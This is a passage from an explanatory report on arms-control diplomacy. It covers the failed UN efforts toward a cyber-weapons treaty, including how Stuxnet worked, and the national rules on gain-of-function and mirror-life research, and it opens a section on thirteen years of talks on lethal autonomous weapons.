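Guthrie doubts that governments would trust a shared system if they could not see how it reached its conclusions. If they trained it on classified information, it might also leak their secrets. Software could help spot inconsistencies in declarations or trade records, but a government accused of cheating would still have to decide whether to let anyone into its laboratories.

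## Why is there no treaty on cyber weapons?

Governments have agreed to ban biological weapons, though nobody inspects for them. They have never made such an agreement on cyber weapons, the software and techniques used to break into computer systems to disrupt or damage them.

### Russia's proposals

In September 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned the UN Secretary-General of "information weapons" that could be as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. In its first draft resolution, Russia raised the idea of banning the most dangerous ones. The General Assembly adopted a milder text without a vote, asking governments only for their views on the threat, on definitions and on possible principles. The United States had the most advanced capabilities at the time, so it would have given up the most under a ban.

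In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan circulated a voluntary code of conduct. States would promise not to use networks for hostile acts or spread information weapons. They would also promise to curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". The same month Russia published an outline of a binding convention that defined information war broadly enough to include psychological campaigns meant to destabilise a society.

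Six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group led by China and Russia, sent the UN a revised code in January 2015. It dropped the pledge on information weapons, which was the part most like arms control, but kept the pledge on speech that incites separatism and extremism. Russia updated its outline of a convention in 2023 and still promotes it.

### Information or networks?

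Russia and China use the term "information security", which covers online content as well as computer systems. By this definition, a foreign website that encourages protests and a virus that shuts down a power station are both attacks. Western governments use "cybersecurity" to mean the protection of networks and data. They feared that a treaty on information security would give governments a legal excuse for censorship and oblige democracies to restrain their own media.

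They argued instead that existing law already covers attacks on networks. This position also suited them, because existing law restricts how a state may use cyber weapons but not which ones it may build. Britain was open about this in July 2026, when its delegate told the UN that states have the right to use cyber capabilities within the law.

The two sides are now a little closer on what counts as a threat. Meyer (2026) notes in *Global Cyber Security* that the UN report all states accepted in July 2025 warned of covert information campaigns by governments. But Western governments mostly want to expose such campaigns, while Russia and China want each state to control the information that reaches its people. China presented a position paper on "digital sovereignty" that July, according to the state broadcaster CRI (2026).

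### How Stuxnet worked

Even without this dispute, a treaty would have to limit an unusual kind of weapon. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted building it.

The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet spread through USB drives and local networks. It exploited four flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. Such flaws are called zero-days because the maker has had no time to fix them, and code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit. Stuxnet also carried digital signatures stolen from two Taiwanese companies, which made Windows treat it as legitimate software.

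Stuxnet did nothing on most computers except spread. It searched for a Siemens industrial controller connected to motor drives that ran at the speeds of enrichment centrifuges. When it found one, it monitored normal operation for about two weeks, then raised the drives' frequency from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, which could damage the rotors. About four weeks later, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. An earlier version attacked the plant's valves instead, and replayed recorded readings so that the operators would see nothing wrong.

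Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, though outside analysts cannot be sure how many of them Stuxnet had broken.

### Why code is hard to limit

Inspecting a cyber weapon can make it useless, whereas a missile still works after inspection. If Stuxnet's builders had joined a treaty limiting cyber weapons in 2008 and had to show inspectors their arsenal, anyone who read the code could have told Microsoft about the four flaws it exploited. The repairs would have protected Natanz, Stuxnet's target, along with everyone else. Roughly the same thing happened after Stuxnet was discovered in 2010. By the end of that year, Microsoft had fixed all four flaws, and criminals had copied one of the exploits.

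An exploit can keep its value for a long time if nobody reveals it. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-days and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. AI systems that find software flaws may shorten this period. Inspectors cannot see a cyber weapon without learning the secret that makes it work, so the transparency–security trade-off is unusually severe for these weapons.

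Even under a complete ban on cyber weapons, governments would have a reason to keep their exploits from being ruined, because they also use them for spying, which none of them has offered to give up. In 2011 researchers in Budapest found a program called Duqu that shared much of Stuxnet's code but only collected information. An inspector who found the shared code could not have known whether it was for sabotage or spying. An intruder who can read the files on a power company's computers can often delete them too, and may not decide whether to do so until a crisis.

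The choice of target sometimes suggests whether hackers are spying or preparing an attack. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, partly because the networks held little worth spying on. China denied involvement. Such a judgement may be enough to plan a defence, but it would be hard to use as proof that a country had broken a treaty.

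Limiting the number of cyber weapons would not work, since anyone can copy a program for free. The people and test equipment used to develop a weapon are harder to hide than its code. Stuxnet's builders, for example, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges before using it. But a laboratory with centrifuges looks like ordinary nuclear research, and most attacks don't need such elaborate testing.

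A treaty could avoid these problems by banning certain attacks instead of the weapons themselves. Victims would then notice many violations without inspections, but they would still have to show who was responsible. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

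Governments identify many attackers, but proving it in public can expose their own spying. In December 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, and some independent experts doubted the evidence it released. The *New York Times* then reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years. Stronger public proof would have exposed that operation. Russia wants a rule requiring states to provide evidence when they accuse another state. This is reasonable in principle, but it would also help attackers, because their victims would often have to stay silent or reveal how they knew.

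### The eleven norms

The UN assigned the subject to small groups of experts chosen by governments. The first group failed to agree on a report in 2005. Later groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2013 group, which included experts from China, Russia and the United States, accepted that international law applies in cyberspace.

The 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed by consensus. Under the most important ones, states should not damage infrastructure that the public depends on, harm another country's computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks. States should also protect their own infrastructure, help other states that ask, report software flaws responsibly, and keep hidden harmful functions out of products. The rest concern human rights, cooperation against criminals and terrorists,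 sharing information, and weighing all the evidence before blaming anyone.

In December 2015, five months after the experts had finished work on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack too, and Russia denied responsibility. Meyer judges that states have often ignored the norms, and points to the widespread planting of malicious software in rivals' power grids and water systems.

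That practice also exposes a gap in the norm's wording, which covers activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its operation. Software that sits dormant in a power grid has arguably not damaged or impaired anything yet. States could rewrite the norm to cover it, but that would also restrict their own spies.

### The breakdown of 2017

The next group failed to agree on a report in June 2017. Western experts wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence, the law on responding to wrongful acts and the law of armed conflict all apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war, and the Russian and Chinese experts also opposed the wording.

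Cuba still makes this argument. In July 2026 its delegate said that treating a cyberattack like a military attack would let states claim a right to respond with force, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript. This is a fair worry about self-defence, especially if the victim might blame the wrong country, but a poor argument against applying the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians however a war began. Brazil pointed out at the same meeting that if this law legitimised cyber warfare, it would legitimise every other kind of war too.

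In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies. Russia won a vote for a working group open to every member state, and the United States won one for another small group of experts. Both produced reports by consensus in 2021, and the reports largely agreed. A second open working group then met from 2021 to 2025. Its chairman reached consensus on the final report partly by cutting references to the law of armed conflict from successive drafts, as Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, describes.

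### What the Global Mechanism can decide

The working group's main achievement was a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It holds a full meeting every year, starting in July 2026, and a review conference every five years. Two less formal groups, one on security threats and one on helping countries improve their defences, were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

The Global Mechanism can adopt reports, recommend new norms and develop practical measures. The most useful measure so far is a directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident, which has been running since May 2024. The Mechanism cannot impose legal obligations. Its mandate allows it to discuss "additional legally binding obligations", but under its consensus rule any state can stop that discussion from becoming a negotiation. Its two smaller groups cannot make decisions themselves.

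States have also kept outsiders away by objecting to their attendance. Members blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. One objection was enough, and the state did not have to give a reason. Among those excluded were legal scholars from the University of Exeter who had helped to write a handbook on how international law applies to cyber operations. Private companies run most of the networks under discussion, so the talks are missing some of the people who know most about them.

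### Who wants a treaty?

On 22 July the delegates debated whether existing law is enough.

| Position | Examples | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| For new binding law | Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Algeria | States can ignore voluntary norms without consequences, and old law does not fit cyberspace well |
| Open to it later | Brazil, Cameroon, Malawi | States should first establish whether the law has gaps |
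| Too early | Ireland, the Pacific Islands Forum | Many countries still lack a clear understanding of existing law or the lawyers to apply it |
| Against | United States, Israel, South Korea, Ukraine | Existing law is sufficient, and states should follow it |

China called Russia's outline a very good basis for discussion. The American delegate said the United States would not accept any wording that suggested a need for new obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting. France said the keenest supporters of a new treaty were the ones violating existing law.

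France's complaint is justified in Russia's case, but Russia's hypocrisy does not make its argument wrong. Iran argued more persuasively that governments would not have needed a cybercrime convention if existing law had been sufficient. But the convention mainly helps police obtain evidence from abroad, which the law on the use of force was never meant to do. The need for such a convention does not show that the law on attacks between states has a similar gap.

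Russia wants to make the norms binding, but it rejects any system in which states report to each other on how they are following the existing voluntary ones. Meyer's organisation, ICT4Peace, has proposed that governments regularly review each other's conduct. Russia seems unlikely to let other states check whether it follows binding norms if it will not accept even reports on voluntary ones.

Kiribati, with 120,000 people and a delegation of three, explained why small countries might hesitate to take on another treaty. It had spent three years negotiating the cybercrime convention, and at the end its networks were "not one day better defended". It wanted help understanding existing law first. By October 2026, only 37 states had published their own interpretation of how that law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava,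 2026). Joint statements by the African Union and the European Union bring the total to more than 100.

### The American–Chinese pledge of 2015

Governments have also tried narrower agreements. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets to help its own companies. The pledge was not a treaty, and it did not cover ordinary spying, such as the recent theft of records on about 21.5 million people from the American government's personnel office, which American officials attributed to China.

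The security company FireEye counted about 60 network break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By then the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it thought the remaining hackers had become more careful. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at seven American firms in the first three weeks after the pledge.

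The pledge probably helped to keep the numbers down for a while, though the threat of sanctions may have mattered more. The United States had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies just before Xi's visit. Compliance declined as relations worsened. In November 2018 a senior American intelligence official said that China was breaking the agreement, and the next month the United States charged two Chinese men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies. China denied the accusations.

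The two governments did not have to define a cyber weapon to make this pledge, and they did not need inspections because victims could look for evidence in their own networks. But whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its purpose. If a Chinese hacker copied the design of a jet engine, American officials might not know whether the design had gone to the air force, which the pledge allowed, or to an aircraft manufacturer.

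### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added hacking tools to its lists. The aim was to stop companies from selling surveillance software to repressive governments. The group defined "intrusion software" as software designed to escape detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data or change how a program runs. Companies would need a licence to export the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, or the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

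Security researchers objected that they need the same knowledge to protect people. To show a software maker that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes an exploit for it and explains how the exploit works. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. When the United States proposed rules in May 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking competition in Tokyo because of similar rules in Japan.

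The researchers were right, and governments eventually accepted most of their case. The United States withdrew its proposal, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted reporting security flaws and responding to cyberattacks from the controls. Revised American rules took effect in 2022.

The controls have had less success against their intended targets. Italy gave the surveillance company Hacking Team a general export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked files had revealed the company's dealings with repressive governments. Israel is not a member but follows similar lists, and it licensed exports of Pegasus, spyware that researchers later found on the phones of journalists and activists. The controls depend on each government's willingness to refuse licences, and they do not cover weapons that a state builds for itself.

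### The cybercrime convention

The UN's cybercrime convention is the only global treaty to come out of Russia's diplomacy on the subject. Most Western countries already belonged to the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty that now has 82 parties. Russia refused to sign, apparently because it thought one article infringed its sovereignty, and later drafted its own treaty.

Russia also wanted the new treaty to cover "extremism" and "subversion". Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains that other governments kept most such offences out, and that the treaty deals mainly with crimes such as hacking and fraud. Countries that join must be able to intercept internet traffic and preserve electronic evidence when another country's investigators ask for help.

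The convention also requires member states to make it a crime to produce or sell hacking tools for criminal use, but only when people act without legal authority. A military hacker working under orders normally has that authority at home, so the convention does not stop any government from building cyber weapons.

This treaty is reviving the old dispute over information. The United States has not signed it. In January 2027, governments will meet to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which Propp sees as a new opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council in August that the protocol was needed to keep terrorists from using new technologies, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026).

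## Why are experiments that make pathogens more dangerous left to national rules?

Governments have never negotiated a treaty text on experiments that make viruses or bacteria more dangerous, although an accident in one country could start a pandemic that reaches all the others. For cyber weapons, they have at least had draft treaties to debate.

### What "gain of function" covers

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Similar changes happen constantly in nature, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. Most of this research is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin or crops to survive drought, so a law against all of it would ban a large part of modern biology.

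The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. Officials have struggled to define them. In 2016 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reserved the phrase "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses the same phrase for any change to a microbe's traits, including the removal of a trait, that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. An experiment that made a slow-spreading bacterium deadlier would meet GAO's definition but probably not the board's.

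A regulator also has to classify an experiment before anyone knows the result. A researcher who alters a virus to learn how it infects cells may find that it spreads better, worse or no differently.

### The ferret studies of 2011

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air did not die, and nobody knew how either virus would behave in people.

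In December 2011 the advisory board asked both journals to leave out the details that someone would need to repeat the work, though it had no power to order this. The researchers and their supporters answered that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of experts, mostly flu researchers and public health officials, who favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board then reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

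In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, to allow time for discussion. The halt lasted a year. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the American government issued new rules for work on H5N1 and other pathogens in February 2013, a month after the halt ended.

The halt is the closest this research has come to an international limit. It covered laboratories in several countries, and nobody has shown that any of them broke it. But the researchers belonged to a small field where most people knew each other, and many depended on the same few funders. They also decided for themselves when to resume.

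### How likely is an accident?

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated the expected death toll from one laboratory doing this work at between 2,000 and 1.4 million a year. Records from American high-containment laboratories showed four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year. Earlier studies suggested that one worker infected with an easily transmissible flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Together, these figures give a laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied that chance by the number of people such a pandemic might kill.

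Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory had far better protection than the average one, including vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He calculated that an accident there would lead to onward transmission less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of ordinary laboratories to estimate the risk at one with extra precautions, and assumed that a virus that spreads between ferrets would also spread between people. Fouchier multiplied the failure rates of several safeguards as if they were independent, but a laboratory careless enough to let one fail will probably let others fail too. Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate is still the better guide because it starts from accidents that happened. Even if it is a hundred times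 too high, the expected toll is 20 to 14,000 deaths per laboratory-year, which is a lot to accept without a clear benefit.

The benefits are even harder to measure. GAO reviewed papers and reports, mostly from 2019 to 2024, and interviewed eight experts. It found that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. There was broad agreement that the risks were real, but not on how far the work had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Supporters say the research helps them judge which wild viruses to prepare for. Critics say surveillance is too patchy to use such findings well, and that safer experiments could supply much of the same knowledge.

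### Proposals for international rules

The Biological Weapons Convention bans only work with a hostile purpose, so it does not cover the experiments of Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted to prepare for a pandemic. An accidental leak from a laboratory doing such work would not break the treaty either, and adding inspections would not change that.

The American advisory board called in early 2012 for an international discussion of how to govern these experiments. John Steinbruner and colleagues at the University of Maryland had already designed a legally binding system in 2007, but no government took it up. Under their plan, local committees would approve experiments of limited danger, national authorities would approve more serious ones, and an international body would have to license the most dangerous few in advance.

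In 2022 a commission organised by the medical journal *The Lancet* recommended giving the WHO authority to oversee the safety of research programmes that collect or genetically alter dangerous pathogens. Governments did not act on this. That year the WHO published a voluntary framework for responsible research in the life sciences, with advice for governments, funders, universities and journals. In 2024 the WHO's member states adopted a resolution urging each other to manage laboratory risks better, but it is not legally binding either.

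The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to be binding, but it sets no limits on experiments. It deals with laboratory risk only in general terms, as a subject countries should address in their plans to prevent pandemics. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and on what drug companies should give in return, such as vaccines. The talks were due to end by May 2026 but were still going on in September, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). The annex leaves each country to decide what its laboratories may do with pathogens, and easier sharing would, if anything, put dangerous samples in more places.

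Two obstacles to a treaty on these experiments seem to have mattered more than the incentive to cheat, which is the usual explanation for failed arms control. Scientists disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous, so governments had no agreed limit to write into a treaty. And the United States, which paid for much of the research, could restrict it through grant conditions without negotiating with anyone. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state cheats because new weapons would strengthen it against a rival. That does not fit this case well, because a flu virus that escapes from a laboratory would harm the country that made it along with everyone else. Governments therefore have a common interest in preventing accidents.

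The argument over the origin of COVID-19 has since made an agreement less likely. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied the information the group needed to assess the laboratory explanation. An international authority would need the same kind of information, and the Chinese government now has good reason to think that outsiders would use it to assign blame. Meanwhile, the United States has left the WHO.

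### American rules from 2014 to 2025

Accidents at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived the dispute in the United States over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. One of the accidents may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That October, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

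The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review system for proposals that might create or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. A panel would weigh the risks and benefits before the department funded the work. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. The panel saw only a handful of projects, because the funding agency decided which ones to send it.

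COVID-19 brought more pressure, partly because American grants had paid for studies in Wuhan that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one behind the pandemic. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that required special review for more kinds of experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Lipsitch, who had criticised the old rules for years, gave the new policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought it much clearer but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects under review. GAO made a similar complaint about the health department's reviews two years later.

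The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered its replacement and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began carrying this out two days after the order with its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June, it ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest.

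NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses themselves, according to a *Science* report republished by Huxiu (2026). Neither kind of research seems likely to start a pandemic. The suspensions suggest that officials applied a broad definition without much judgement about how each disease behaves.

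### The ban of July 2026

The replacement was due within 120 days of the order but took more than fourteen months. In *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) bars federal funding for work on any biological agent that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
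2. weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The last of these covers the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which American scientists have rebuilt. The 2024 policy would have required the strictest review for such work without banning it.

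Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get funding, but only after a new board has reviewed it. The board must include specialists in fields from microbiology and ethics to law enforcement, and the government must publish its members' names. The board has 90 days to review a project, or 30 in an emergency or when national security is at stake, and can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared safe. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that funding agencies would no longer review their own projects. This is mostly fair, but the board only makes recommendations, and the agencies still decide what to fund.

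A researcher whose work unexpectedly produces one of the banned outcomes must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Universities must certify that they comply, and a false certification could expose them to a fraud claim.

Scientists called the 2025 order vague and overly broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time. The new policy kept most of the order's wording. Lipsitch told *Science* that the ways agencies could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

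Lipsitch is right on both counts. The government refuses an experiment with a "substantial risk" of a banned outcome and reviews one that "could potentially" produce it, but the policy doesn't specify how large a risk is substantial. Under a footnote, funders should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which is odd for a ban. A lenient official could use these passages to approve nearly anything, while a strict one could stop routine work on treatable diseases, because the policy applies to every pathogen instead of a fixed list.

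The penalties will probably push universities towards the strict reading of the policy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. The evidence does not fully support this, since the policy exempts the development of essential medical products. Gronvall's other objection, that researchers often cannot predict their results, is harder to answer. The American Society for Microbiology would rather money were spent on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

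Clear guidance from the agencies could solve some of these problems. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so the deadline either passed in mid-November 2026 or falls in mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH's own requirements are ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the guidance as something to watch for.

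### What national rules cannot reach

The American policy works through grants, so its force depends on who is paying.

| Research | What the July 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Federally funded, in the United States | Bans the seven categories; requires board review of borderline work |
| Federally funded, in a "country of concern" such as China | Bans all life sciences research |
| Federally funded, in other countries | Requires safety oversight up to American standards, as well as the rules above |
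| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life sciences grants | Allows it, but the institution must report dangerous or borderline work every year |
| Privately funded, at an institution with no federal money | Recommends similar checks |
| Foreign, with no American money | Encourages other countries to stop |

The gap in the rules for privately funded research has already mattered. In 2022 Boston University researchers made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested it in mice. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, university officials said the federal review rules did not apply because the government had not funded the work. Under the new policy the university would have to report such a study, but could still carry it out.

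According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee approved in September 2025, would set up an independent board with power over federal grants only. Another Senate bill would cut off research grants to any institution that does certain gain-of-function work. That would pressure universities that use private money for this work, but it would not affect companies that receive no grants.

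Rules on synthetic DNA have the same weakness. Suppliers can check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and from July 2027 researchers with NIH money will have to buy from suppliers that do. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend screening to all other buyers. The July policy also leaves out most work done purely on computers. It allows someone to use AI to design a new virus, because the ban applies only when a researcher proposes to make one. The White House will set up a group to monitor developments at the design stage, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

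Other countries have used laws that apply regardless of who funds the research. China's 2021 biosecurity law classifies biotechnology research by risk and requires organisations to register the more dangerous kinds or get approval for them. On paper, this reaches further than the American system, though outsiders have little way to judge how strictly officials enforce it.

In the ferret dispute, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, because European rules against the spread of weapons covered the information in it. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the next year, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether scientific papers need licences. Kawaoka, who worked mainly in Wisconsin, needed no Dutch licence for a very similar study.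 If only one country is strict, researchers can do the same work in another.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, without strong new evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The result could be lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no natural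 limit on their spread. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells. The group thought that success was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support the work.

The American policy of July 2026 adopted this request in a footnote, which counts creating mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. According to the *Science* report, no government has yet passed a law against creating them, and some scientists think a ban would be premature.

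Their caution has some basis, because the danger is still theoretical and mirror molecules on their own could make useful, long-lasting drugs. But a ban on creating living mirror cells could still allow the molecules. Mirror life is also much easier to define than dangerous work on influenza, and no company or army depends on it yet, so governments could agree to a limit now while giving up very little. Agreement may be harder in ten years if laboratories have by then built most of the parts of a mirror cell.

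## Why have thirteen years of talks produced no treaty on autonomous weapons?

In November 2013, governments agreed to discuss weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets on their own. At the time, armed forces used such weapons for little more than shooting down incoming missiles, so most states could have accepted a limit without giving up much. By November 2026, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones had struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, though armies had not yet widely introduced drones that could do this.

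### What counts as autonomous?

Autonomy is a matter of degree. A pilot may steer a drone by video all the way into a tank. Another drone lets the pilot mark the tank and then steers itself, so it can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. A third searches an area, compares its camera images with stored images of tanks, and attacks whatever matches. Most people would call only the third autonomous, but all three could use the same airframe, camera and chip.

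Software determines whether a drone waits for a person to approve the target. An army could remove the approval step with an update the night before an attack and restore it before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would therefore learn little from looking at the drone. They would learn more from reading its software, but only about the version installed that day, and they would also see military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place drones since 2006 in their "dead zone" for arms control for much the same reasons.

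The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has spent years working on a definition of these weapons under the CCW. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets the type of target in advance, or if it only damages equipment. The delegates argued over very small changes in wording. In early 2026, the chair explained why the draft now used "operator" instead of "user" and "loss of life" instead of "death", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

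When the experts finished in September 2026, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation chosen by officers and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. A missile sent against one identified column of tanks would apparently fall outside the definition, while one programmed to attack any tank it found would fall inside.

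Defining autonomous weapons by capability would prevent a government from exempting a drone by calling it a surveillance aircraft. But if a software update can add the capability, almost any modern armed drone is close to meeting the definition.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out the best-known version of this approach in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

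The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on those that target people directly. It doubts that a machine could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire weapons designed to target people.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of use. The weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that other objects, unlike tanks, may be lawful targets only temporarily. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it could be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

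The experts' draft of July 2026 prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires, and it called for human judgement and control, realistic testing and predictable performance. It left out the ban on targeting people and the rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, though the ICRC still considered it enough to start negotiating. But most of the draft's firm prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking civilians, repeated existing law, and the December version had introduced its list of measures for human control with "should", not "must".

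### The talks from 2013 to 2026

CCW members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created the expert group. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality. They also agreed that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. All the members could accept the principles probably because none had to give up or change a weapon.

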